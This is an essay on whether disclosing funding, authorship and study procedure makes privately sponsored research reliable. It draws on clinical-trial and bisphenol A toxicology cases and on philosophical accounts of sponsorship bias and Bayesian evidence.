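# Can Funding Disclosure and Documented Procedure Stand In for Reliability in Privately Sponsored Research?

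## What sponsored research discloses and what reliability requires

Privately sponsored research is research that a company or other private body pays for, often because it has something to gain or lose from the answer. A drug maker pays for trials of its own drug, and a food company pays for studies of diet. The sponsor may use its own staff, give money to a university, or hire a contract research organisation (a firm that runs studies for a fee). Private sponsorship is common in medicine. Industry paid for 57% of the $94.3 billion that the United States spent on biomedical research in 2003, according to *The ICMJE and URM* (Van der Weyden, 2007).

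Some privately sponsored research is excellent. *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* gives the example of Shuji Nakamura, who won a Nobel Prize for developing the blue LED at the Nichia Corporation, and adds that companies may be the only available funders in some fields. Bravo and Elliott, in *Industry-Funded Science and Its Consequences for Reproducibility*, conclude that commercial interests can both improve and reduce reliability.

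Private funding raises concern because it can create a conflict of interest, where a secondary interest, such as profit, tends to influence judgment about a primary one, such as the validity of research. A conflict of interest is a risk, but a study that has one can still be correct. Sponsorship bias is the actual harm, a systematic tilt of results or conclusions towards the funder's interest. In *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias*, Leefmann (2021) uses the term for the finding that commercially funded research favours the funder more often than publicly funded research does.

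Companies usually respond to doubts about research they sponsor by naming the funder, listing who did what, and publishing how they planned and ran the study. Readers then know a good deal about where the result came from. Whether this gives them reason to believe it depends on how much a sponsor can influence the result in ways the published information leaves out.

### Where a sponsor can act

Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials, which compare a treatment with something else in groups of patients. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* identifies three ways a sponsor can still influence a study whose methods meet high standards: through how the sponsor frames the question, how the researchers actually carry out the study, and how fully they report it.

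Research begins with the choice of question, which sponsors can influence. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes work by Fabbri and colleagues on research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% of the projects examined lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health, and 10% examined highly processed food. Even if every project were flawless, together they would still draw attention away from food.

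A trial's design determines what it can find. The same paper cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo (a dummy treatment), another of the company's own products, or a different dose of the same drug. The results may be correct, but a doctor learns little from them about whether the drug is better than a competitor's.

The endpoint, the outcome that a trial measures, can matter even more. Leefmann retells a case reconstructed by the philosopher Bennett Holman. Many doctors believed that certain extra heartbeats could trigger sudden death after a heart attack, and several companies had drugs that suppressed them. The companies and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a conference to decide what the approval trials had to show. The expert panel, led by a cardiologist with industry support, favoured suppression of the extra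 beats as the endpoint, and the FDA accepted it, although some attendees doubted that it was enough. The earlier trials correctly showed that the drugs suppressed extra beats, but this mattered much less to patients than survival. In a later trial that counted deaths, 56 of 730 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo.

Reliability also depends on how the plan is carried out. In 2010 the drug company Roche published a trial of its influenza drug Tamiflu in 395 volunteers and described it as double blind, meaning that neither the volunteers nor the investigators knew who was taking the drug. In a history of sponsorship bias for the James Lind Library, Tom Jefferson reports that he and his colleagues found in the manufacturer's certificates that the drug and placebo capsules had caps of different colours. A volunteer who saw only one kind might not have guessed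 which it was, but anyone who handled both could tell them apart. Editors and peer reviewers could not have found this problem from the article, and Jefferson leaves open whether it was a simple mistake.

Analysis depends on who holds the data. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors whose rules most leading medical journals follow, addressed this in a 2001 joint editorial, *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*. The editors wrote that academic investigators might have little say in the design, no access to the raw data and a limited part in interpreting them, and that many accepted these terms because the sponsor would otherwise find someone else. Jefferson's history gives an example of a sponsor's control over the analysis. The maker of the painkiller rofecoxib had tested it in people with Alzheimer's disease or cognitive impairment,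 and its internal analysis showed excess deaths among those who took the drug. The company left out the deaths in the two weeks after patients stopped treatment and reported no excess to the FDA.

Sponsors can also help write the papers. A company may employ some of the authors or pay professional writers, and in ghost management it steers papers that other people sign. The medical journal editors' rules allowed much of this. Matheson (2016) observed in *The ICMJE Recommendations and pharmaceutical marketing* that they accepted manuscripts produced by commercial teams, as well as company ownership and analysis of trial data.

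A sponsor can also add to publication bias by withholding unwelcome trials. This bias distorts the published record because some results are more likely to appear than others. Published reports can also omit parts of a trial. Jefferson cites a review by Golder and colleagues, who compared published reports with fuller unpublished versions. Readers of the published reports alone would have missed between 43% and 100% of the adverse events, with a median of 64%.

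Promotion determines which of the surviving results doctors hear about. Leefmann reports that in the heartbeat case, companies published the same study several times in high-ranking journals, sent reprints to doctors, and hired friendly researchers to teach cardiology seminars. A doctor who came across the same finding in several places could easily have mistaken it for separate findings.

### Three forms of openness

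In 1917 Torald Sollmann, a member of the American Medical Association's Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, objected that because drug firms kept their clinical reports secret, nobody could tell how many were trustworthy and how many were careless or "accommodating". Medical journals began to require openness in earnest only in the 1980s.

Funding disclosure is a published statement of who paid for a study and of its authors' financial ties. The *New England Journal of Medicine* adopted the first conflict-of-interest policy at a major medical journal in 1984, according to *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals*. Its editor, Relman, wrote in *Dealing with conflicts of interest* (1984) that links between industry and academic scientists were not new but had grown more pervasive and complex as biomedical discoveries gained commercial promise. Disclosure spread slowly, and *Declaring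 financial competing interests*, a survey of five general medical journals, found declarations in only 52 of 3,642 articles from four sample years between 1989 and 1999. Of those 52, 38 came from 1999.

Authorship accounting consists of rules and statements about who contributed what to a paper, including paid writers. *How Industry Uses the ICMJE Guidelines to Manipulate Authorship* notes that ICMJE has given guidance on authorship since 1985. Huth and Case (2004), in *The URM*, trace the detailed criteria of 1988 to a run of scandals, when the editors were debating fraud and the listing of authors who had not done the work. The rules therefore began as a defence against dishonest researchers, and the editors later adapted them to sponsors, much of it in a 2001 editorial. By then contract research organisations were receiving 60% of drug companies' research grants, and the editors began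 to require authors to disclose the sponsor's role along with their own. ICMJE (2026) has since added that all authors should be able to review the data behind the results, and that agreements with sponsors should expressly provide for this.

Documented procedure is the public record of how researchers planned and carried out a study. It may include a registration, a protocol (the detailed plan), a reporting checklist, or proof of compliance with a laboratory standard. The best-known checklist is CONSORT, for trials that assign patients to treatments at random. It first appeared in 1996 because reports of such trials left out so much that readers had to guess what the investigators had done. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items, including the funder's role in design, conduct, analysis and reporting.

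Registration became a condition of publication soon after. In 2004, ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration* announced that the editors' 11 journals would consider a new trial only if a public registry had listed it, with its planned outcomes, by the time the first patients enrolled. The rule covered trials that began enrolment after 1 July 2005. The editors required registration because, they argued, results that threaten financial interests are especially likely to stay hidden. A public, dated record like this, made before researchers collect their data, is called a preregistration.

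### Reliability and justification

A way of producing results is reliable if it tends to yield true ones, including negative results when the truth is negative. A person is justified in a conclusion if they have evidence that supports it to the degree claimed. A study can be reliable even if its readers have no good evidence that it is, and readers can have good evidence for a result that turns out to be false.

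Alvin Goldman's "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979) set out process reliabilism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes as the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. Eyesight in good light mostly produces true beliefs, so the beliefs it forms are justified, unlike those formed by wishful thinking. In sponsored research, the theory applies both to the way a trial is run and to the reader's habit of believing trials that come with a funding statement and a registration number. One can ask how often each leads to the truth.

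David Armstrong, another early reliabilist, compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. The comparison also shows the limits of openness. A thermometer's maker could print its name on the case and publish every step of the calibration, and repeated readings could agree perfectly. The thermometer may still read two degrees high, perhaps because the maker calibrated it against a water bath that was two degrees cooler than labeled.

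Suppose a nurse uses this thermometer and treats any reading above 38 °C as a fever. If a patient's temperature is 39 °C, the thermometer reads 41 °C and the nurse correctly finds a fever. If it is 37 °C, the thermometer reads 39 °C and the nurse finds a fever that does not exist. The nurse won't notice the fault as long as every patient has a fever. Similarly, a way of testing drugs that always favours the drug will be right whenever the drug works, so the definition of reliability has to include negative results.

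The maker's name and the calibration notes are proxies. A proxy is an easily checked feature that people take as a sign of reliability but that is not reliability itself. Here, reliability is the match between the reading and the temperature.

### Three claims about openness

People who say that an open study deserves more belief may mean any of three things, and editors' documents tend to blend them. ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025) state that complete disclosure "helps to maintain trust in the scientific process", and the same passage leaves readers to judge whether an author's ties bear on the paper. Disclosure is thus treated both as a reason for trust and as information for a judgment readers have yet to make.

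Openness is evidence of reliability if reliable studies are open more often than unreliable ones, and the larger the gap, the stronger the evidence. Suppose that half of a hypothetical 100 studies are reliable, and that 90% of the reliable ones and 60% of the unreliable ones disclose everything. Then 45 reliable and 30 unreliable studies are fully open, so a reader who picks an open study has a 60% chance of getting a reliable one, up from 50%. If every journal required full disclosure and every study complied, all 100 would be open and the chance would fall back to 50%. Whatever the figures, a rule that makes everyone disclose removes any value disclosure had as a sign of reliability, though the rule may do good in other ways.

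Another claim is that openness makes research more reliable. A thermometer maker who must publish the calibration steps may take more care over them, and a sponsor that has publicly named its main outcome may hesitate to swap it for a more flattering one. The evidence for such effects often concerns the quality of reports. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, in which reports were more complete on 25 of 27 checklist items in journals that endorsed CONSORT. They add that nobody can prove the endorsement was the cause. Even if it was, the review measured how fully researchers described their trials, and describing a badly designed trial fully does not improve its design.

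The remaining claim is that openness lets others check reliability. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* makes this its main argument: without transparent reporting, readers cannot evaluate how reliable a trial is. Hopewell and colleagues also warn against using the checklist as a measure of quality, since it does not prescribe methods. On this view, openness gives readers little reason to believe a result until someone has checked it, and they can check only what is on record. The owner of the thermometer can find the two-degree error by repeating the calibration with a sound water bath, but rereading the maker's notes will not reveal it if they give the temperature on the original bath's label instead of the actual one. The Tamiflu capsules posed a similar problem. Researchers following CONSORT are now expected to report how similar the compared treatments were, but those who believed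 that the capsules matched could have answered sincerely and still been wrong. Jefferson's group needed the manufacturer's certificates to check whether they did.

The following sections first cover when a sponsor's influence leaves a result unjustified. They then assess each claim in the order a reader meets the parts of a study, from the funding statement and author list to the registration and checklist. After that, they cover the safety evaluations that AI developers pay for, run or control.

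## When a sponsor's influence makes a result unjustified

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with a result biased by a sponsor's interests, and several test their answers on the safety research on bisphenol A. Manufacturers use this chemical in hard plastics and food can linings, and traces of it pass into food. It imitates the hormone oestrogen, so toxicologists wanted to know whether small doses harm animals exposed in the womb or soon after birth. The case is useful here because the industry-funded researchers kept thorough records and followed a legal standard for laboratory work.

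### The bisphenol A studies

In 2002 the toxicologist Rochelle Tyl and her colleagues at RTI International, an institute that tests chemicals under contract, published a study in which three generations of rats ate bisphenol A in their feed. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, funded the institute's work on the chemical. Each group had 30 animals of each sex, and doses ranged from about 0.001 to 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The researchers found no effects at 5 milligrams or below. *Qualichem In Vivo* describes the study as critical to setting the dose that European regulators treated as harmless.

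Tyl used CD-SD rats. According to Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008), in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, this strain shows effects of the kind Tyl looked for only at 50 micrograms or more of ethinylestradiol per kilogram a day. Ethinylestradiol is the potent oestrogen in contraceptive pills, and a woman on the pill takes about 0.3 micrograms per kilogram a day. If the rats barely respond to a strong oestrogen, a low dose of a weak one might harm people without visibly affecting the rats.

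The study complied with Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a set of rules for safety studies that companies submit to regulators. The FDA issued the first version in 1978, after a two-year investigation of sloppy work at private testing laboratories. Customers of Industrial Bio-Test, one of the largest of these laboratories, had to re-examine more than 4,000 of its tests, and three of its employees went to prison for doctoring data.

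Under GLP, a laboratory must follow a written protocol and written operating procedures, document its staff's training, keep all its data and accept independent quality checks. *Enhancing Credibility of Chemical Safety Studies* argues that such studies are more credible because readers can be confident that the investigator followed the specified protocol, though the philosopher Kevin Elliott has criticised the paper's criteria for credibility. A compliant record is good evidence that the laboratory carried out the reported design and recorded its data accurately, but not that the design could have detected the harm. As Myers and colleagues point out, the rules don't cover the quality of the design or the sensitivity of the tests. A laboratory can therefore follow them honestly and still miss a harm because its rats are insensitive to the chemical.

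The trade associations and their critics agreed on more than their tone suggested. Becker, Janus and colleagues (2009), writing for the American Chemistry Council and other trade associations in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments*, called GLP indispensable for confidence in safety studies. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) replied in *Good Laboratory Practices* that they did not object to GLP's original purpose of reducing fraud through better records. The trade associations then accepted, in Becker, Janus and colleagues (2010), *Good Laboratory Practices*, that regulators should weigh every study on its scientific merits, whether or not it followed GLP. In practice, the dispute was about what regulators had done. According to *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies to Assess Human Exposure*, the FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had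 relied on a few GLP studies and set aside nearly 1,000 others.

Tyl (2009) gave the fullest defence in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*. She pointed out that regulators pair GLP with test guidelines, which prescribe group sizes, routes of exposure and outcomes. Experts from government, universities and industry help to write these guidelines, and an outcome is included only after validation. Many of the academic studies used small groups or injected the chemical. The route matters because the gut and liver inactivate more than 95% of a swallowed dose before it reaches the general circulation. University researchers also often leave negative results unpublished, whereas GLP laboratories must report all their data.

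Tyl also denied that the rats were insensitive. The US National Toxicology Program had detected effects of ethinylestradiol in rats of this type, and her own laboratory had seen effects of estradiol, the main natural oestrogen, in rats from the same supplier. But her laboratory used 180 to 200 micrograms per kilogram a day, so its result shows that the rats could respond to a large amount of oestrogen and gives little evidence about their response to small amounts.

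Researchers usually settle such a question with a positive control, a group of animals given a substance already known to cause the effect. If those animals show no effect, the test has probably failed. The 2002 rat study had no such group, and Tyl replied that the guidelines did not require one. European regulators later asked for a study in mice, and Tyl's team included estradiol as a positive control. Female mice given estradiol reached puberty at 20.6 days instead of 25.5.

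Myers and colleagues objected that the estradiol dose, around 100 micrograms per kilogram a day, was far too high. Bisphenol A is roughly 1,000 times weaker than estradiol when acting through the best-known oestrogen receptors, so a test that needs 100 micrograms of estradiol to show an effect would need about 100 milligrams of bisphenol A. Tyl answered that she had chosen the dose that produced the fullest range of effects, and that an earlier study had found one effect at a tenth of that concentration. By her critics' arithmetic, even that lower concentration would correspond to about 10 milligrams of bisphenol A, well above the doses in dispute.

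They also disagreed about what the technicians had weighed. The prostates of untreated mice in Tyl's study averaged more than 70 milligrams, compared with about 40 in other laboratories, and Myers and colleagues suspected that the technicians had included other tissue. Tyl replied that prostates grow with age and that her laboratory's slides showed no stray tissue. But in her comparison list of untreated mice from other laboratories, only 77-week-old animals had prostates above 60 milligrams, and her own mice were 16 to 19 weeks old. GLP records cannot settle this dispute, because a technician can accurately record a weight that includes other tissue.

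Philosophers' versions of the case sometimes merge two episodes. In *What is epistemically wrong with research affected by sponsorship bias*, Reutlinger (2020) treats the failure of diethylstilbestrol (DES), another potent oestrogen, to produce an effect as a finding about CD-SD rats. But the two industry-funded studies in which DES failed, both from 1999, used CF-1 mice. They were attempts to repeat a finding from the laboratory of Frederick vom Saal, a co-author of Myers, that tiny doses of bisphenol A enlarged the prostate. Neither bisphenol A nor DES had any effect. Myers and colleagues concluded that the experiments had failed, and an expert panel of the National Toxicology Program rejected both. Tyl countered that vom Saal had recommended the DES dose and that nobody had replicated its supposed effect. A positive control can show that a test is insensitive only if researchers agree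 on what effect the control should have had.

The choice of rat cannot explain the whole pattern of results. In a 2005 survey that Reutlinger cites, vom Saal and Claude Hughes left out every study that had used CD-SD rats. Of the remaining studies, 94 of the 98 with government funding reported effects at low doses, but none of the 8 with industry funding did. Vom Saal had a stake in the answer and eight is a small number, but the gap is far too wide to be chance. Some of the gap may come from the type of study. Tyl cites a large guideline study in rats, funded by the Japanese health ministry, that also found no effects at low doses.

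US agencies later tried to resolve the dispute with a joint programme called CLARITY-BPA. FDA scientists ran a large GLP study in rats, and academic laboratories examined animals from the same programme for outcomes they chose themselves. In 2018 the FDA concluded that its study supported the safety of existing uses, while several academic teams reported effects at low doses. In 2023 EFSA cut its tolerable daily intake of BPA by a factor of 20,000, chiefly because of changes in immune cells in mice, an outcome that Tyl's studies had not measured. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment disputed the new figure, but the European Union later banned BPA from most materials that touch food.

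### Why the profit motive is not a sufficient answer

Many philosophers of science deny that the industry studies went wrong simply because commercial interests influenced them, since they think that values from outside science also influence good research. Their main reason is the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough, and this depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A toxicologist who fears missing a poison will accept weaker evidence of harm than one who fears banning a useful plastic.

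A sponsor can use the same reasoning. *The Limits of Conventional Justification* (Ohnesorge 2020) describes a review by the epidemiologist Richard Doll, funded by the Chemical Manufacturers' Association, of the risks of vinyl chloride, another ingredient of plastics. Doll left brain cancers out of the calculation of deaths because only one study had linked them to the chemical and nobody had tested the link independently. Taken alone, this looks like ordinary scientific caution. Sikorski (2024) concludes that values of this kind should play no part in justifying results, since anyone who admits them must also accept funder bias as legitimate science. Philosophers who do admit them need another way to explain what the sponsored researchers did wrong.

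### Breaking the research community's rules

Wilholt (2009), in *Bias and values in scientific research*, traces the fault to the relations between scientists. Researchers cannot check everything their colleagues report, so they have to rely on one another, and they can do so only if they know roughly what risks of error the others accept. If one laboratory called a result significant at a threshold of 0.05 and another at 0.09, readers would not know what "significant" meant. No particular threshold is logically required, but the community needs to share one. On this view, researchers are biased when they breach such a shared standard, written or unwritten, to make a preferred result more likely. Wilholt thinks the industry toxicologists did this, because their field had learned not to test for oestrogen-like effects in CD-SD rats.

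Naming the rat strain in the methods section has some value, since toxicologists who know the rule can see that the study broke it. But disclosure does not undo the breach, and readers from outside the field will not recognize it from the strain's name.

The bisphenol A case also raises the question of which field's standards should apply. Academic hormone specialists had good reasons to avoid these rats, and by their conventions Tyl made a serious mistake. But her study followed the standards of regulatory toxicologists, even in leaving out a positive control.

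A deeper objection is that a convention can itself be bad. Reutlinger gives the example of Sheldon Sommers, a scientist paid by the tobacco industry, who testified in court that smoking was not a cause of lung cancer "in the scientific sense". Sommers explained that a cause had to be both necessary and sufficient for its effect, and some smokers never get lung cancer. If medical researchers had shared that definition, Sommers would not have broken any convention, but the argument would have been just as poor.

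Ohnesorge develops this objection using drug trials. Companies leave unpublished an estimated 95% of results from phase 1 trials, the earliest tests of a drug in people. No convention forbids this, yet publishing the results could help researchers recognise harms in similar drugs without making benefits harder to detect. Ohnesorge uses the term "structural industry bias" for cases where a sponsor's influence creates or preserves a standard that works badly in this way.

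Ohnesorge's remedy is to treat conventions as provisional, as physicists did with thermometers. To define an even temperature scale, they needed a substance that expands evenly, but they could not check whether a substance did so without already having a scale. So they chose one by convention and later tested mercury, air and alcohol thermometers for consistency. Toxicologists can likewise compare how well tests on different strains of rat detect known oestrogens, and drop the strains that perform poorly even if everybody uses them. This is harder when researchers dispute what a good test should have found, as with DES in mice.

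Openness can do more here than under Wilholt's account. In the phase 1 example, the problem is that results are missing, so publishing them fixes it. Detailed records from many laboratories would also let researchers compare their methods. Disclosing that a company funded a trial does neither, and certifying compliance with a poor standard may even help keep that standard in use.

### Claiming more support than the data give

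According to Reutlinger, research that suffers from sponsorship bias is wrong if and only if the researchers make false claims about how strongly the data support a hypothesis. The mistake is presenting the result from CD-SD rats as evidence that low doses are safe for people, not using the rats in itself.

Reutlinger argues for this using Bayesian confirmation theory, in which a result E supports a hypothesis H if it makes H more probable given what researchers already know, K: P(H | E, K) > P(H | K). Reutlinger takes H to be that low doses do not cause cancer. Tyl's studies tested for harm to reproduction and development, so a better H for them is that low doses are harmless in general, with E being that the treated animals look normal.

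Suppose a reader initially gives H a probability of 50%, and harmless doses leave the animals looking normal 95% of the time. In a sensitive strain, harmful doses might produce a normal result only 20% of the time, so a normal result would raise the probability of H to 83%. In a strain that barely responds, harmful doses might produce a normal result 90% of the time, so a normal result would raise the probability only to 51%. If the rats could not respond at all, it would stay at 50%. A researcher who knows the strain is insensitive but reports the result as if it raised the probability to 83% makes a false claim about how strongly it supports H.

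The argument does not depend on Bayesian statistics. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who works in the rival frequentist tradition, holds that data support a hypothesis only if it has passed a test it would very probably have failed if it were false. Mayo calls a test that a false hypothesis is bound to pass "no test at all". The argument also does not require knowing what the researchers intended, which outsiders can rarely find out.

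On this view, openness can repair a great deal if it changes what the authors claim. For example, a paper could truthfully report that low doses had no visible effect on rats that respond weakly to oestrogen. If the paper names the strain but not its sensitivity, only specialists will see the problem. Naming the funder may prompt a reader to ask about the rats, but it does not correct for their low sensitivity. Sometimes readers need the full data. The maker of the arthritis drug Celebrex sponsored a year-long study, and the published article reported fewer side effects than with older drugs. The article used only the first six months of data, and the advantage disappeared over the whole study.

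Daniel Steel, another philosopher, argues that sponsored researchers can also mislead without saying anything false. In a trial of the antidepressant Paxil in adolescents, 11 of the 93 who took the drug had serious adverse effects, compared with 2 on placebo. The article nevertheless concluded that the drug was "generally well tolerated". This could be literally true, since most patients had no serious problems. Reutlinger replies that scientists would take the phrase to mean that serious problems were rare and hardly more common than on placebo, which was false. His reply is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend on how one reads a vague phrase. The article disclosed both figures in its results section, which gave careful readers what they needed, but its conclusion could still mislead someone reading in a hurry.

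Leefmann raises a different problem, using the heart drugs that suppressed extra beats and increased deaths. The researchers who ran the early trials had data that supported the conclusion that the drugs would help patients, given what much of their field believed about the beats. They could not easily have known how the conference had chosen the endpoint. Reutlinger's account therefore seems to clear them, although commercial interests had shaped the standard they used.

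A defender of the account can answer that the expert panel made the false claim, because the evidence linking the extra beats to survival was inconclusive. Leefmann accepts that the panel was wrong but thinks this explains too little. An unfunded panel could have made the same mistake in good faith, and the account cannot distinguish that error from bias. Choosing an endpoint also required weighing quicker approval against patients' survival, which cannot be done with data alone.

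Leefmann finds both approaches insufficient but prefers the social one, with an addition. The trial researchers kept to their field's standard, so the breach must lie in how the panel set that standard. The panel's members should have heard the critics, considered all the relevant evidence and chosen a standard that reflected the research community's concern for public health. But this addition relies partly on the account it is meant to replace. Leefmann argues that open discussion is more than a convention because a claim is more likely to be true if people can confirm it independently from several perspectives, which is a point about evidence. Reutlinger's question about support is therefore more basic for a reader deciding whether to believe a particular result, while Leefmann's account helps explain how a whole field can get the answer wrong.

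It also shows that disclosure would have to extend beyond the trials themselves. Each heart-drug trial could have named its funder and published its full protocol without revealing that the panel's leader had industry support or that dissenters had struggled to be heard. Readers would have needed to know this about the conference, and few would have thought to look for it in a trial's record.

### Whether the result depends on who paid

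Reutlinger's *Objectivity as Independence* counts evidence as objective if it would have been the same had other scientists done the work or used other methods. Objectivity is therefore relative to the alternatives considered, and evidence that stays the same under more changes is more objective. The alternatives can include a different funder. There must also be no sign of a defeater, a fact that undermines the comparison, such as a second team having confirmed the result with an unreliable method.

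In *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, vom Saal and Myers (2010) counted more than 200 government-funded animal studies that found effects of bisphenol A at low doses, while no industry-funded study found any. This seems to count heavily against the industry studies, but a comparison of existing studies cannot show directly what one study would have found under another sponsor, because the two groups of studies also differed in size, in the outcomes they measured and in how the animals received the chemical.

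Whether the sponsor made a difference also depends on what one holds fixed. Some government-funded scientists used CD-SD rats at first, and they found no effects either. With the method fixed, then, the result did not depend on the sponsor and so looks objective. Only the condition about defeaters blocks this conclusion, because the rats' insensitivity makes the agreement worthless as evidence. If the sponsor can choose the method, the result does seem to depend on the sponsor. Government-funded researchers gave up the strain once they learned of its weakness, and most of those who used other animals found effects. A sponsor is more likely to influence which test is chosen than how the measurements are read, so a reader should ask which test a sponsor with the opposite interest would have chosen.

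Readers can use a funding statement to identify which interest to vary in this thought experiment, and another laboratory can use a full protocol to repeat the study. But an independent team that follows the protocol exactly, with the same strain and doses, will probably get the same result for the same bad reason. To find out whether the choice of rat mattered, the team would have to use a more responsive strain, or at least give some rats of the original strain a low dose of a known oestrogen.

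## What a funding disclosure tells a reader

A trial "funded by the manufacturer" may be one that the company designed, ran and analysed, or one for which it gave a university a grant and took no further part. Researchers who study sponsorship have to decide which trials count as industry-funded. Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials*, counted a trial as industry-funded if a company paid for any part of it, but not if the company only donated the drug.

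A donated drug can be worth a great deal. In *There's Still Too Much Uncertainty About Conflict of Interest Bias* (PLOS Blogs), Hilda Bastian describes a heart drug that costs more than $250,000 a year in the United States. German researchers estimated that buying it for a medium-sized trial would add €40 million a year to the cost. Bastian knows of only one small study of whether donated drugs bias trials, and it showed no effect. A 2022 review by Scott Graham and colleagues found no adequate study of whether large payments bias results more than small ones. A reader can therefore infer from a company's name alone only that someone with a stake in the answer contributed something.

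### Judging research without regard to its funder

Some toxicologists think the funder's name should not affect how much a reader believes a study. Elliott (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Criteria for Research Credibility*, cites a 2008 statement in which the Society of Toxicology called for judging research on its scientific merit alone, regardless of who paid for it or where it was done. The Society also holds that a nominee's employer and funding should not determine whether they get a seat on an expert panel.

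The toxicologist Christopher Borgert argues in *Why Disclosure is Insufficient to Assure Research Integrity* (2012) that science is about measurements, not scientists. On this view, anyone who discounts a study because a chemical company paid for it commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin. Borgert recalls a 1931 book in which a hundred authors attacked Einstein, who is supposed to have answered that one would have been enough if he were wrong. Borgert would have journals require researchers to post their laboratory notebooks, instrument outputs and statistical methods online instead of asking about money.

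An accurate measurement is accurate whoever paid for it, but readers of a published study did not see it taken. A doctor reading about the Tamiflu trial had to trust that the capsules looked alike, whereas Einstein's critics could work through his equations themselves. If readers knew everything about how a study was done, the funder's name would add nothing. They never do, so the funder's interest is evidence about what may have happened out of sight. A reader can reasonably be less certain of a result because a company paid for it, but the payment does not prove the result false.

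Elliott compares biased scientists to faulty instruments. Scientists look for systematic errors in their instruments and correct for them, and Elliott sees no reason to treat errors in people differently. Suppose the nurse with the thermometer learns that many thermometers from the same maker read too high. The patient's temperature does not depend on the maker, but the nurse has a good reason to check the reading with another thermometer.

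Borgert accepts part of this argument. He states in his slides that objectivity demands mistrust of the scientist, and he lists blinding, randomisation and replication as ways to act on it. Researchers use these methods because people's hopes can influence their results, so what the people involved hoped to find matters where the methods leave gaps.

*Enhancing Credibility of Chemical Safety Studies*, which James Conrad wrote with Richard Becker of the American Chemistry Council, rejects industry funding as a reason to doubt a study and calls such a test "antithetical to science". Yet the first of its ten criteria for credibility is that the investigator has disclosed the funding, and Conrad and Becker say that a question about funding should prompt readers to apply the other nine. That advice makes sense only if the funder has some bearing on how likely the study is to contain an error.

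Elliott's main objection is that most of the ten criteria are proxies too. At best, for example, credible studies pass peer review more often than others, but passing does not make a study credible. Ideally readers would assess the evidence directly, but regulators lack the time, and even experts miss things. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *British Medical Journal*, admitted that companies' hired researchers could stay ahead of his peer reviewers. A reader who ignores the funder therefore discards one proxy and relies on others, several of which have less evidence behind them.

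### How much to discount a sponsored result

Sponsored studies tend to favour their sponsors. In a comparison Elliott cites, 6 of 43 industry-funded studies of four suspect industrial chemicals found evidence of harm, while 71 of 118 other studies did. In a review of 206 studies of soft drinks, juice and milk, those whose funder had a stake in the result were four to eight times as likely to favour that funder's interests. Figures like these show that the funder matters, but not how much to discount a particular result.

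Suppose researchers test 1,000 drugs, half of which work. An unsponsored test gives a favourable result for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. That makes 400 correct favourable results and 100 mistaken ones, so a drug with a favourable result has an 80% chance of working.

Suppose that companies sponsor tests of another 1,000 drugs and 675 of the results are favourable. One possible reason is that the companies have biased the tests so that 90% of the drugs that work get a favourable result, as do 45% of those that don't. If half of the drugs work, 450 of the favourable results are correct and 225 are mistaken, so a drug with a favourable result has only a 67% chance of working.

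Another possible reason is that the test is sound and the companies have dropped their weaker drugs before testing. If about 79% of the remaining drugs work, the ordinary test will again give 675 favourable results, but 633 of them will be correct. A drug with a favourable result then has a 94% chance of working.

| | Drugs that work | Favourable if the drug works | Favourable if it doesn't | All results that are favourable | Chance the drug works after a favourable result | Chance the drug works after an unfavourable result |
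|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsponsored test | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Sponsored, tilted test | 50% | 90% | 45% | 67.5% | 67% | 15% |
| Sponsored, sound test of better drugs | 79% | 80% | 20% | 67.5% | 94% | 49% |

The funding statement would be the same in both sponsored cases. A reader who thought the two explanations equally likely would average 67% and 94% to get about 80%, the same as for an unsponsored test. But this 80% is less stable, because a single fact about the test could move it a long way in either direction. When a drug fails a test that someone has tilted in its favour, the failure counts against it more than a failure in an unsponsored test would.

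The philosophical paper *Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence* treats the problem formally. Its title refers to a rule of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, that people should use all the evidence they have. In its model, a conflict of interest influences a study's result in two ways. Company money can pay for a better study, and the company's interest can also bias the result in ways that a quality rating would miss. Let e be a favourable result, h the hypothesis that the treatment works, and c a conflict of interest. A favourable result then supports h more strongly with a conflict than without one if

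P(e | h, c) / P(e | not-h, c) > P(e | h, not-c) / P(e | not-h, not-c).

Each side is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the test favours a drug that works than one that doesn't. In the example above, the ratio is 80/20 = 4 for the unsponsored test and 90/45 = 2 for the tilted one. The paper uses this result to argue against a flat discount for every sponsored study, since a well-funded study could have the higher ratio.

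The paper also argues that better methods cannot fully explain why sponsored studies are so often favourable. Reviews, including one by the Cochrane collaboration, have found that conflicts of interest make favourable results between 1.3 and 4 times as likely. The paper's model assumes that only 0.1% to 1% of new treatments bring significant benefits, so most favourable results are false alarms. Under that assumption, the paper calculates that better methods could make favourable results at most 1.8 times as common. The argument could go further, because the model also assumes that better studies produce fewer false alarms. If nearly all favourable results are false alarms, better methods should make favourable results less common.

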